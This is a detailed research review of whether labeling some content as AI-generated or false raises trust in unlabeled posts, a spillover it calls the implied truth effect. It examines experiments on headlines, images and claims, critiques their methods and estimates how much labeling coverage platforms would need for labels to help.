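The wider research on warnings suggests that they work on the content that carries them. In their review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) conclude that warnings reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) found that warnings lowered trust in false posts whether they came from the platform, fact-checkers, other users or an AI system. In *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, Martel pooled 21 experiments with 15,983 participants, who saw either no warnings or warnings on a high proportion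 of the false headlines. Warnings reduced belief in false headlines, even among people who distrusted fact-checkers, but the pooled results don't separate out the false headlines left without a warning in the warning group. A sample of that size might well be large enough to detect the implied truth effect, if enough headlines went unflagged.

Field studies have a different problem, which is that the warnings may also affect the posts used for comparison. Most recent field studies look at community notes, which are corrections that users of X write and rate. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compared posts that received a note with synthetic controls, which are weighted blends of similar posts without one. It found that posts with notes spread through shorter chains of reposts. This method assumes that notes don't affect the comparison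 posts. If notes made people more willing to repost posts without them, the comparison posts would spread further, and the notes would look more effective than they were.

Studies disagree even about how notes affect the posts they are attached to. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one analysis in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) judges the data on effectiveness insufficient. It cites a finding that posts with a "misleading" note got 37% fewer retweets than posts judged "not misleading". Both groups had been assessed, so the comparison doesn't cover posts that nobody assessed. To measure spillover on a platform, researchers would have to hide all notes from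 a random group of users and compare how that group and other users treat posts that never received a note.

So the evidence for the implied truth effect comes mainly from two experiments by one team. The null result from Clayton's team is compatible with those experiments, and the other studies here could not have settled whether the effect exists.

### Why would a flag on one headline affect another?

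The usual explanation, and the way Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarize the effect, is that people take a missing flag to mean that a headline passed a check. When Pennycook and colleagues asked some of the participants who had seen warnings in Study 1, 21.5% said that untagged headlines had been checked and verified. In Study 2, 38.3% of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps said this, compared with 16.0% of those who also saw "TRUE" stamps. The implied truth effect disappeared in the group that saw both stamps, where the belief was less common, as the Bayesian model predicts. However, participants answered after the task by choosing from a short list of options, which may have suggested the idea to some of them.

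A dubious headline may also look better simply by contrast with one stamped "FALSE", without the reader drawing any conclusion about fact-checkers. Clayton and colleagues mention a contrast effect as one way that tags could raise belief in other stories. Contrast with false headlines alone can't explain why the third group in Study 2 showed no implied truth effect, since it saw just as many "FALSE" stamps. But "TRUE" stamps could also make unstamped headlines look worse. That would also help explain why the group's willingness to share unstamped headlines fell below the control group's, when the inference account predicts no change. Pennycook's team suggest instead that factors beyond perceived accuracy affect sharing, such as concern for one's reputation.

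An experiment could separate these two explanations by keeping the stamps the same and telling some people that Snopes checked 90% of headlines and others that it checked 20%. If inference is responsible, unstamped headlines should gain much more credibility in the 90% group, whereas contrast should produce nearly the same gain in both groups.

Flags might also draw attention to themselves and leave less scrutiny for everything else. Mitrevska and colleagues found some evidence that labels attract attention. They recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people looking at faces, some labeled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human". Labeled faces drew a stronger early brain response and more fixations, but each fixation was shorter and total viewing time did not increase. However, the study measured how people look at a single picture, not whether a label on one post reduces scrutiny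 of another. The attention explanation also fits Study 2 badly. The third group saw twice as many stamps as the "FALSE"-only group, so unstamped headlines should have gained at least as much, but they did worse. Participants also had to answer a question about every headline, which made them less likely to neglect unstamped ones than people scrolling through a feed, where attention may matter more.

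On present evidence, inference is the best explanation, with contrast perhaps adding to it.

### What carries over to AI labels

Readers can infer that unlabeled items passed a check if they see labels on some items and believe that someone checked the rest. AI labels meet both conditions, since many people think that platforms scan for AI content. However, a missing AI label bears only on how an item was made, while a missing fact-check flag bears directly on whether a claim is true.

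People may use AI labels to judge whether a headline is true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers doubted headlines with an AI label even when they were true or written by a person, because readers assumed they were entirely AI-generated. If readers take the label as a partial warning that a headline is false, they could take a missing label as some assurance that it is true.

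Every flag in the headline experiments was correct, so the unflagged headlines did contain a larger share of true stories. The same accuracy can't be assumed for AI labels. If they mostly catch harmless pictures, the same small rise in trust in unlabeled pictures could be a mistake.

Nor is there a simple equivalent of the "TRUE" stamp, since a camera's signed record can't vouch for a caption.

The size of the effect may not carry over to images either. Participants in Study 1 could already tell true headlines from false ones fairly well, with average ratings of 0.54 and 0.21, so they could draw on what they knew about politics and the news as well as on whether a tag was missing. Realistic AI pictures give viewers far fewer other cues. Mitrevska and colleagues argue that when people can't tell a generated face from a real one, the label becomes their only cue to its origin. A missing label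 could therefore influence viewers more than a missing tag on a headline does, and an experiment on images might find the effect with fewer participants.

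## Do AI labels on some images make unlabeled images look real?

Wittenberg and colleagues raised this possibility in a 2023 policy brief for MIT, when there was little direct evidence on how AI labels affect even labeled images. They reasoned from the implied truth effect for fact-checks. Several of them had also surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China about how well nine labeling terms described 20 types of content. People most consistently matched "AI-generated" with content made by AI, whether or not it was misleading, and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. But respondents said that either kind of label would make them less confident that the events shown had taken place, so they might be reassured when even a neutral label about origin is missing.

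### How labels affect the images that carry them

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein et al., 2025) tested the direct effect in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some saw no label, and the rest saw one of several labels in a small banner under the image.

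In the second experiment, which used 29 different posts, 4,356 participants rated how credible the image was after doing an unrelated task to take their minds off the post and its label. Labels still lowered the image's credibility by 0.34 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.42), and also lowered belief in the post's claim. A notice that AI had generated the image and a notice that the image could mislead people each reduced its credibility. A label with both notices reduced it by 0.38 standard deviations, less than the sum of the two separate effects.

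These experiments could not measure spillover, because each participant saw only one post. Wittenberg and colleagues chose that design to limit how much deceptive content participants saw, and they expected labels to have less effect in a real feed. Some participants admitted missing the label at first glance, even with only one post to look at.

### A feed with half its AI images labeled

Pawelczyk and colleagues built a small feed in which only some AI images had labels. In April 2025 they recruited monthly Instagram users in Germany through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analyzed the answers of 877 people. Each person saw 12 mock Instagram posts with blurred account names and no like counts. Six had real photographs from news outlets' accounts, including one of the Bavarian politician Markus Söder at McDonald's. The other six had AI-generated or AI-altered images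 that the researchers found through the fact-checking team of the German press agency dpa. One showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring after his 2024 fight with Jake Paul.

A control group of 290 people saw no labels. Another 291 saw the label "AI-generated" on three of the six AI images, and 296 saw "Misleading" on three, with a note that the post contained AI-generated media and might mislead. The researchers randomized which three AI images had labels and the order of all 12 posts. For each post, participants answered "Did the event shown in the image above actually take place?" The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

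Both labels lowered ratings of the images that carried them by about 0.09, or a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. There was no measurable difference between the two wordings. These are the average ratings for each AI image:

| AI image | No label | "AI-generated" | "Misleading" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Tyson with a Palestinian flag | 0.389 | 0.255 | 0.248 |
| Julian Assange | 0.382 | 0.254 | 0.256 |
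| Greta Thunberg with an altered sign | 0.350 | 0.217 | 0.244 |
| Putin and Trump at dinner | 0.207 | 0.117 | 0.129 |
| Green Party congress | 0.193 | 0.137 | 0.110 |
| British police and imams | 0.108 | 0.088 | 0.070 |

Labels lowered ratings most for the images that people found most believable. Ratings of the Tyson image fell by more than 0.13, whereas ratings of the police and imam images were already too low to fall much.

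The direct effect in the German study by Pawelczyk and colleagues is slightly smaller than the 0.34 standard deviations that Wittenberg's team found for an "AI-generated" label's effect on image credibility. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe their effect as slightly larger than the one Wittenberg's team found, but they use the figure for belief in the post's claim, which is 0.14. Image credibility is a closer match to a question about whether an event took place.

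The spillover was much smaller than the direct effect. After seeing at least one label, participants rated unlabeled posts 0.019 higher (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), or 0.057 standard deviations. This is equivalent to about one rating in 50 moving from one end of the scale to the other. Pennycook's team found a smaller increase, 0.011, for headlines without fact-check tags. The effect might be larger for images because they give viewers fewer other cues, but the two confidence intervals overlap too much to be sure that it is larger.

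### Why the type of image matters

The 0.019 figure combines extra trust in unlabeled fakes, which is harmful, with extra trust in real photographs, which makes people more accurate. Participants had plenty of room to become more accurate about the six real photographs, which had an average rating of only 0.63. The most trusted one, of people in Berlin celebrating the fall of Assad, was rated 0.74.

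Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) also found that people doubt real photographs. They showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real news agency photograph or a matching AI image, and many people thought even the real photograph was AI-generated. Those who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter or to rate the outlet highly, even when the photograph was real. Participants' beliefs about the image were not randomly assigned, so some of that gap may come from people who already distrusted the outlet. Still, the result suggests that honest publishers could benefit if labels elsewhere restore some confidence in real pictures.

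Pawelczyk and colleagues also analyzed unlabeled real photographs and unlabeled AI images separately. The spillover was 0.024 for the photographs, which was statistically significant, and 0.011 for the AI images, which was not. If those estimates are right, the labels made participants slightly better at telling the two apart, because ratings rose more for the photographs.

The experiment was too small to establish that difference, as the researchers acknowledge. The estimated gap between the two spillovers was 0.012, with a standard error of 0.013, so the data are consistent with an equal spillover for both types of image and with one only for photographs. The gain of 0.011 for unlabeled fakes was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but that doesn't rule out a real gain.

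The choice of fakes may also have kept that figure low. Without labels, the AI images averaged 0.27, so most participants already doubted them. The fact-checkers had found visible errors in the Tyson picture, including a misshapen face tattoo and a missing chest tattoo. A missing label might make a picture without visible flaws more believable than it could make one that looks wrong. Image generators have improved since early 2025, so the effect on unlabeled fakes could be larger today.

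### Did participants trust unlabeled posts too much?

Labels covered half of the AI images in this feed and none of the photographs, so a missing label should have halved the odds that a post was fake. Someone who was 63% confident that a photograph was real should have become about 77% confident, a rise of 14 percentage points. Confidence actually rose by 2.4 points, so participants relied on the missing label far less than the coverage justified.

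Participants had no way of knowing that coverage, but if we treat their ratings as probabilities, we can calculate what coverage would have justified their response. Under Bayes' rule, a rise from 0.63 to 0.65 is right for someone who thinks labels catch about 10% of AI images. The rise for unlabeled AI images implies about 5%. Both figures are below the 14% that Indicator's audit measured on Instagram, so the average participant showed no sign of false assurance, even compared with a platform where coverage is poor. Their response would still be false assurance if labels caught almost none of the deceptive images.

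A change in the average rating could come from a small group of people who treat a missing label as proof that an image is real. If about 6% of participants had become certain that every unlabeled post was real, and everyone else had ignored the labels, that would explain the whole rise for photographs. But it would also have raised the ratings of unlabeled AI images by more than 0.04, about four times the estimated increase. Some people may reason this way, but this experiment gives little evidence that many do.

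### How reliable is the estimate?

The researchers' first hypothesis compares labeled images with unlabeled images in the control group, but the analysis uses all 5,262 ratings of AI images, six from each of the 877 participants. About half of the unlabeled ratings therefore come from people who saw labels on other images. If those labels made the unlabeled images more believable, the comparison slightly exaggerates the direct effect. This problem is minor, because a spillover of 0.011 or even 0.019 would exaggerate the direct effect by less than 0.01, leaving it at about −0.09.

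The order of the posts is a more serious problem. In the study's codebook, a rating is "exposed" only if the participant had already seen a label. With three labels placed at random among 12 posts, people in the labeled groups would have rated a quarter of their unlabeled posts before reaching the first label. Those early ratings count as unexposed, along with the control group's, so exposed ratings tend to come later. Their average position works out at about the eighth post, compared with between the fifth and sixth for unexposed ratings.

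The reported regressions adjust for which image a person was rating, but not for when they rated it. If participants' trust rose by as little as 0.008 per post, that drift alone could produce an apparent spillover of 0.019. If their trust fell, the true spillover would be larger than the estimate. Comparing the randomly assigned groups without regard to post order would avoid this problem, but it would dilute the effect by including ratings made before anyone had seen a label.

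The researchers also departed from the methods they had registered in advance. They dropped a planned fourth group with a combined label because their budget would have left every group too small. They had also planned to put at least one labeled image among the first three posts, but used a fully random order for technical reasons and lack of time. As a result, about 38% of people in the labeled groups would have reached the fourth post without seeing a label. The researchers had no demographic data on the people they excluded, so they could not check whether those people differed from the rest. Only ten people stopped voluntarily, which limits this problem.

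The researchers disclosed these departures, and none looks like an attempt to find a more favorable result. The second hypothesis predicted that "Misleading" labels would raise trust in unlabeled posts more than "AI-generated" labels would, but the reported test compares the labels' effects on the images that carried them. It therefore doesn't establish whether the wording affects trust in unlabeled posts, which matters to a platform choosing between the two labels.

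The participants were young and unusually skilled with the internet. Their average age was 31, only 20 were 55 or older, and their average internet skills score was 4.3 out of 5. The study also used only 12 images, so one unusual picture could noticeably affect the results. Even classifying the images can be hard. In the Thunberg picture, someone had changed the words on her sign from "Free Palestine" to a slogan attacking Israel, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary photo editing could account for the change. The question of whether the event took place is also ambiguous for such images, because Thunberg did hold up a sign and Tyson did fight Jake Paul.

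### A larger study that found the effect

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which a total of 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, and partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic. These experiments are the strongest evidence for the effect on unlabeled content because together they had more than 12 times as many participants as the German experiment.

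The study is weaker evidence that the effect is harmful. The abstract gives the direction of the change but not its size, and a sample of that size can detect changes too small to matter much. The abstract also refers to "unlabeled content" without separating real photographs from AI images. If most of the increase was for photographs, partial labeling may have made people more accurate, as it may have done in Germany.

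### A near-zero effect with two possible explanations

*It Works When It Works*, by Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, reports two experiments. In the first, labels made people less likely to think that a human had created a political image, whether or not AI had generated it. People evidently believe AI labels even when the labels are wrong. The second experiment tested whether seeing labeled AI images made people more likely to attribute later, unlabeled AI images to a human. It found only "limited evidence" of this, with a total effect close to zero.

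This outcome is narrower than the German experiment's because it concerns who made the picture, not whether the event happened, and covers only unlabeled AI images. The German estimate for those images was also small and indistinguishable from zero, so the two studies are compatible. *The Unintended Consequences* is compatible with both if much of its increase came from real photographs.

Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong offer another explanation. They argue that the near-zero total comes from two effects that cancel out. In their account, labels imply that later unlabeled images are authentic, but they also make people more skeptical, which lowers trust in those same images. The support for this comes from splitting the total effect into pathways, a method called mediation analysis. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

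Total effect = *r* + (*a* × *b*)

Here *a* is how much seeing labels increases skepticism, *b* is how much each unit of skepticism changes the rating of a later image, and *r* is whatever remains, which in this case would be the implied authenticity effect.

Suppose that labels raise skepticism by 0.2 units, and that people who score one unit higher in skepticism rate images 0.1 lower. The skepticism pathway is then −0.02. If the total effect is zero, *r* must be +0.02, which looks like a hidden implied authenticity effect.

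Estimating *b* is much harder than estimating *a*. When researchers randomly assign labels, they can measure how labels change skepticism and the total effect on ratings. But skepticism also varies for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Someone who distrusts the news in general may report more skepticism and also rate every image as fake, which would make skepticism seem to affect ratings more than it does. If the true value of *b* in the example were −0.02 instead of −0.1, the skepticism pathway would shrink to −0.004 and the implied authenticity effect to +0.004. Because the two pathways must add up to the total of zero, any error in one produces an equal and opposite error in the other.

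The two opposing pathways can therefore be read as causal only if nothing else affects both skepticism and the ratings, after adjusting for what the researchers measured. Random assignment of labels doesn't guarantee that. A better test would also randomize skepticism, for example by giving half of each group a general warning about fake images, or would vary what people believe about label coverage. Without such a test, the pathways are a plausible hypothesis, and the near-zero total effect is better supported.

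The hypothesis is still worth testing because the balance between the two pathways might change. If people became less skeptical as they got used to labels but kept the habit of trusting unlabeled images, a total effect near zero today could become positive later. The opposite could also happen, and a ten-minute experiment can't show which is more likely.

### How much coverage is enough?

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that regulators could combine their estimates with a figure for coverage to weigh the benefits of labels against the costs. They don't do the calculation themselves, but a simple version is possible. Let *c* be the share of AI images that carry a label, *D* the direct effect (a negative number) and *s* the spillover onto unlabeled AI images. Compared with a feed without labels, the average change in belief across all AI images is:

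*c* × *D* + (1 − *c*) × *s*

Labels reduce average belief in AI images only if this total is negative, which requires:

*c* > *s* / (*s* + |*D*|)

With a direct effect of −0.09, the break-even coverage is about 11% using the spillover for AI images (0.011) and about 17% using the pooled spillover (0.019). The AI-image estimate is the relevant one in principle, but it is so imprecise that the pooled figure is a useful alternative. Across the confidence interval for the pooled spillover, with the direct effect held at −0.09, the break-even coverage ranges from 6% to 26%.

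The table shows the average change in belief in AI images at different levels of coverage. Indicator's audit found 14% coverage on Instagram and 67% on LinkedIn, and the German experiment used 50%.

| Coverage of AI images | Spillover of 0.011 | Spillover of 0.019 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.006 | +0.014 |
| 14% | −0.003 | +0.004 |
| 50% | −0.040 | −0.036 |
| 67% | −0.057 | −0.054 |

Instagram's coverage falls between the two break-even points, so these estimates don't show whether its labels increase or decrease average belief in AI images. Either way, the change is tiny. Low coverage loses most of the potential benefit of labels, and the harm it might do is small compared with that loss. At LinkedIn's level of coverage, the benefit clearly outweighs the spillover.

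Average coverage can again hide low coverage of deceptive images. In the invented feed of 1,000 posts, labels reached 52% of AI posts but only 10% of the deceptive ones. The overall rate is well above the break-even point, while the rate for deceptive posts is just below it. Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend labeling as much AI content as possible to limit spillover, but extra labels on harmless pictures would not raise coverage of the deceptive ones.

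The calculation also assumes that spillover stays the same however few labels there are. That can't hold all the way to zero coverage, since a feed without labels has no spillover. If spillover instead rose in proportion to coverage, reaching 0.011 or 0.019 at the 50% used in the experiment, labels would reduce average belief in AI images at every level of coverage, so there would be no break-even point.

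Real feeds probably fall somewhere between these two assumptions. Regular users scroll past hundreds of posts, so they may see plenty of labels even when most AI images have none, and a few labels may be enough to make them think somebody is checking. None of these studies varied the share of AI images that were labeled. An experiment could measure how spillover changes with that share by randomly assigning people to feeds with 5%, 25%, 50% or 90% of the AI images labeled. It would need enough participants to analyze photographs and fakes separately.

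The direct effect may also differ outside the laboratory. If people overlooked half of the labels and the direct effect fell to −0.045, the break-even point would rise to about 20% with the smaller spillover and 30% with the larger one. But people who overlook labels on some posts have less reason to draw conclusions from the lack of a label on others, so the spillover would probably fall too.

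## Do AI labels make unlabeled false claims more believable?

Even on a platform that labels every AI image, a real photograph like the one in the Chernobyl post could mislead people who use AI labels to judge whether claims are true.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues first looked for this problem in focus groups held between December 2024 and February 2025. Many participants liked labels and thought they would help expose AI-generated misinformation. Half said they would think worse of a post if its image had an AI label. A few worried that users would rely too heavily on whether a label was present. The team then ran a survey to test how labels affect people's judgments.

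### Three predictions about labels

The survey took place in April 2025 with 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the EU. Each person saw 24 simulated news posts, six for each combination of image (human-made or AI) and claim (true or false). They answered a yes-or-no question about each claim, such as whether anyone had seen a previously unknown species in Chernobyl.

A control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" on all 12 AI images and on nothing else. In a third group, one in three posts was mislabeled, with four AI images left unlabeled and four human-made images labeled "AI-Generated".

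The researchers set out three rival hypotheses before collecting the data. Labels might remind people to think about truth in general, which would make them more accurate on every post. They might make people think harder only about the posts that carry them. Or people might simply treat a label as a sign that the claim is false and a missing label as a sign that it is true. These hypotheses predict different changes in accuracy:

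| | AI image, true claim | AI image, false claim | Human-made image, true claim | Human-made image, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People think harder about every post | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| People think harder about labeled posts | Better | Better | No change | No change |
| People use labels as a sign of truth or falsehood | Worse | Better | Better | Worse |
| Result | Worse | Better | No measurable change | Worse |

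Only the third hypothesis predicts that labels make people worse at anything, and the results matched it in three columns out of four.

This test needed to pair some AI images with true claims. If every AI image had come with a false claim, as in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the test could not have distinguished people who distrusted every labeled post from people who read carefully.

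### How large were the effects?

Across all three groups, participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it was not, so the intended benefit of labels was 2.8 percentage points.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between posts. Its published coefficients imply these rates of correct answers for a typical participant and post:

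| | No labels | Correct labels | One third mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | 84% | 88% | 84% |
| AI image, true claim | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| Human-made image, false claim | 72% | 68% | 69% |
| Human-made image, true claim | 35% | 37% | 35% |

The largest change was a loss of about eight points on true claims with AI images. For example, a reader might wrongly reject the news about Lady Gaga because its picture is AI-generated.

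In the third row, participants were more likely to believe a false claim with a real photograph when other posts had AI labels (p = .002, comparing the control group with both label groups combined). The two label groups did not differ measurably on these posts, so the effect does not seem to depend on the labeling errors. If anything, the model's estimated increase was slightly larger in the correctly labeled group, at about four points.

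Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 0.47 in the control group to 0.41 in the label groups. For example, someone who believes 40% of true claims and 23.5% of false ones has a d′ of 0.47, while someone who believes 39% and 24.5% has a d′ of 0.41. Over 24 posts, that difference is about one extra mistake for every four people. The drop is less than a tenth of a standard deviation and only just reached statistical significance (p = .046), so I put more weight on the pattern across the four types of post than on the overall decline.

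That pattern rests on only six posts of each type, and the model treats the effect of labels as the same for every post of a type. If one or two unusual posts produced much of the change, we should be less confident of seeing it with other posts than the reported p-values suggest.

### False assurance without a gap in coverage

Every AI image shown to the correctly labeled group had a label, but participants in that group still became more likely to believe false claims in unlabeled posts. Missing labels can't explain this, so better watermarks or stricter platforms would not have prevented it.

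This survey's result is also a clearer case of unjustified trust than the fact-check experiments, where unflagged headlines were more likely to be true. In the survey, half of the claims were true whether or not the image was AI-generated, so a missing label gave participants no reason to change their minds about a claim.

But participants believed only about a third of the claims with human-made images, though half were true. The labels raised trust from a level that was too low on average. However, belief rose more for the false claims (about four points) than for the true ones (less than two).

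A missing AI label could be useful evidence about truth in a real feed, if AI images tend to come with false claims. Suppose half the news posts in a feed have AI images, and 60% of those posts are false, compared with 40% of the posts with real photographs. If the platform labels every AI image, a reader who sees no label on a post should lower their estimate of the chance that it is false from 50% to 40%. Participants may have brought a similar expectation from real life. It would have been reasonable, but it was wrong in the survey, which used equal numbers of each type of post. The survey's designers acknowledge that this balance is artificial.

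The mix of posts also determines whether labels reduce belief in falsehoods overall. In the correctly labeled group, belief in false claims fell by nearly five points when the image was AI-generated and rose by about four when it was human-made. On those estimates, labeling every AI image reduces total belief in false claims only if nearly half or more of those claims appear with AI images. That threshold is imprecise because both estimates are imprecise, but on a platform where most misleading posts use ordinary photographs out of context, full labeling could slightly increase the number of falsehoods people believe.

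### What the mislabeled group adds

The third group saw labels on only two-thirds of the AI images, which is closer to conditions on a real platform. They were worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than participants who saw correct labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people who see labels in their feed are more likely to fall for misinformation that uses unlabeled AI images.

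The comparison does not quite establish that labels make unlabeled false claims more believable. Two of the six false posts with AI images had lost their labels, and this alone would make the group's average worse. Spillover would mean that participants believed those two posts more than the control group did. The published results do not show whether this happened, because the tests compare whole groups and the 82.1% figure for unlabeled images mixes posts from the control group with posts from the mislabeled group.

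In the model, correct labels raised the rejection rate from 84% to 88%. If mislabeling had only removed that benefit from a third of the posts, the rate should have been about 87%. It was 84%, the same as with no labels, so something else canceled the remaining benefit. People may have found the unlabeled fakes more believable than they would have in a feed without labels. Or they may have trusted the labels less after seeing some on images that were obviously real photographs, which made the correct labels less effective.

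The survey answers give only weak support to the second explanation. In the mislabeled group, 72% said they had noticed AI images without labels, but so did 67% of the group whose labels were all correct. In the same two groups, 53% and 49%, respectively, thought some human-made images had been wrongly labeled. The questions came straight after an explanation of mislabeling, which may have prompted people to say yes. Even so, participants apparently could not tell whether the labeling was faulty.

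*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how platforms label AI content under EU law, makes the same leap more broadly. It lists this survey among studies suggesting that labels can increase belief in unlabeled misleading AI content. But the survey most clearly shows increased belief in false claims with real photographs, which AI labels are not supposed to flag.

### Why would a real photograph gain from other people's labels?

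The drop in belief in true claims with AI images fits the researchers' suggestion that people trust the platform to label every false claim. To people with that trust, those posts would look as if the platform had marked them as false.

Labels can also make unlabeled false claims more believable to people who understand the labels correctly. Someone in the control group might have rejected the Chernobyl post's false claim because they wrongly suspected that the picture was AI-generated. Someone who saw labels on other posts might lose that suspicion and correctly conclude that the photograph is real. If they then believe the caption because the photograph is real, better information about the photograph has led them to accept a false claim.

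The researchers also suggest that labels might distract people, drawing their attention to the dangers of AI and leaving them less alert to old-fashioned misinformation. Less scrutiny should make false claims more believable without much affecting belief in true ones. Distraction therefore fits better than the other accounts with the finding that belief in true claims with human-made images did not measurably change. But it can't explain why people doubted true claims with labeled AI images. To explain that, the account would also have to assume a general dislike of AI content, which several focus-group participants expressed.

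Studies could help separate these accounts by asking participants whether they thought each picture was AI-generated, as well as whether they believed the claim. If the second account is right, belief in false captions should rise mainly among people the labels had convinced that the photograph was real.

### Headline experiments without a measurable spillover

The main evidence on the other side comes from Altay and Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, which reports two experiments with 4,976 people in total. Participants saw news headlines laid out like Facebook posts, some written by journalists and some by ChatGPT. Half of each kind were true.

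The first experiment, in 2023, had 1,976 American participants and 16 headlines. One group saw labels on all eight AI-generated headlines, and another saw them on only four. A third saw correct labels on four AI-generated headlines and incorrect labels on four human-written ones. The labels did not significantly change ratings of unlabeled headlines in any of these groups, whether a human or AI had written them.

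The second experiment, in 2024, had 3,003 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. Labels on AI-generated headlines raised ratings of unlabeled headlines by 0.04 on a scale of 1 to 6, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. The interval includes zero, but also effects as large as those Pennycook's team found for fact-checks (equivalent to about 0.06 on this scale) and Pawelczyk's team found for AI images (about 0.10).

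The headline experiment doesn't clearly contradict the German-led survey of 1,354 people either. In that survey, belief in posts with human-made images rose by about two percentage points, averaged over true and false claims. The top of the interval in the headline experiment is 2.2% of the scale. A yes-or-no answer and a six-point rating aren't the same measure, but the results differ less than "found a spillover" and "found none" suggest.

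Altay and Gilardi also provide the best evidence on how people interpret AI labels. Labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered their ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while labeling them as false lowered their ratings by 9.33 points. The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines. People seem to treat "AI-generated" as a mild warning rather than as another word for "false".

The label's effect depends on what people think AI did. In the second experiment, some participants read that AI had only polished a journalist's text, and others that it had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. In both cases, the label had no significant effect on ratings compared with the control group. When participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did with no explanation. Participants who got no explanation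 apparently assumed that AI had done all of this. Readers who assume this may also infer too much from a missing label, since AI could still have helped a lot with an unlabeled headline.

### A case where labels helped misinformation

An experiment in China produced a very different result. Between March and May 2024, 433 people rated eight posts about food safety and disease prevention that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated rumors that experts had debunked. Each post could appear with or without a red notice that it had been detected as AI-generated.

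The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of misleading ones by about 0.7. Participants rated accurate posts more than 0.8 points higher than misleading ones when there was no notice, but rated the two about the same when there was one.

The researchers' explanation is that people associate machines with objectivity, especially in China, where official accounts of AI are optimistic. In their view, the label makes a false claim that sounds factual seem more authoritative, but makes an accurate explanation seem to lack the warmth and expertise people expect from a human author. They proposed this after seeing the results, which were the opposite of what they had predicted for both kinds of post.

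I am cautious about the size of the effect. Much of the average increase came from two posts containing misinformation about food safety, whose ratings rose by about one point. The researchers had also picked misleading posts that people in a pretest found unconvincing, which left plenty of room for ratings to rise.

This experiment concerns the labeled posts. It had no group that saw only unlabeled posts, so it can't show whether labeling some posts changed belief in the others. But it casts some doubt on the idea that people everywhere read an AI label as a warning. Where a label makes a false claim more credible, its absence wouldn't reassure readers about that claim.

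### Text or images?

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a spillover that did not appear in the headline experiments, and they suggest this is because people respond differently to visual and textual misinformation. The headlines also came with pictures, so the difference is whether the labels applied to images or to words. That difference still plausibly matters. A photograph can look like proof of a claim, and learning that the photograph is real seems to strengthen that proof. Learning that a person wrote a headline is only weak evidence that it is true, because people have always written false headlines.

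Other research on text is mixed on whether labels change how readers judge the labeled text itself, and any spillover to unlabeled text would have to start with that effect. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) reports that labels led readers to discount accurate AI-generated text along with fabrications. But according to the summary by Höltervennhoff's team, Li and Yang's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy, Message Credibility* found no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share.

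Labels made no difference to how persuasive political messages were in a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). The messages argued for or against policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and they shifted participants' views by almost ten percentage points on average (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*). Most participants believed the labels and were persuaded anyway. People can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it, but few can check a factual claim such as that a new species has appeared at Chernobyl, so they may rely more on the label for claims of that kind.

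### Wording and instructions

Wording is a less promising explanation, because the headline experiments used "generated by Artificial Intelligence" and the image survey used "AI-Generated", which mean much the same. However, some participants might have thought that a label in the corner of a picture covered the caption too, a possibility Höltervennhoff's team acknowledge. This would help explain why belief in true claims with AI images fell so much, since an AI-written caption is a better reason to doubt a claim than an AI illustration is.

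The instructions differed much more. Participants in the image survey were told to identify false claims, and the label groups learned about the labeling system just before they began. Some may reasonably have assumed that the labels were there to help with the task. The control group read that "some posts on the platform contain AI-generated images" but had no way to tell which. That gave them a reason to suspect every picture, including the real ones. Some of the apparent spillover could come from this extra suspicion in the control group, and the survey can't separate it from the effect of the labels.

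The instructions in the second headline experiment may have hidden a spillover. Everyone, including the control group, read that any AI-generated headlines would be "explicitly labeled as such". The control group then saw ten unlabeled headlines, half of them AI-generated, and had good reason to think that people had written them all. A missing label was as reassuring for them as for the group that saw labels on other headlines, so the two groups could have rated unlabeled headlines the same even if people relied heavily on missing labels.

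The first headline experiment does not appear to have included that promise, but only about 200 people in each group rated accuracy, while the others rated their willingness to share, so an effect of a couple of percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The spillover analysis was also exploratory.

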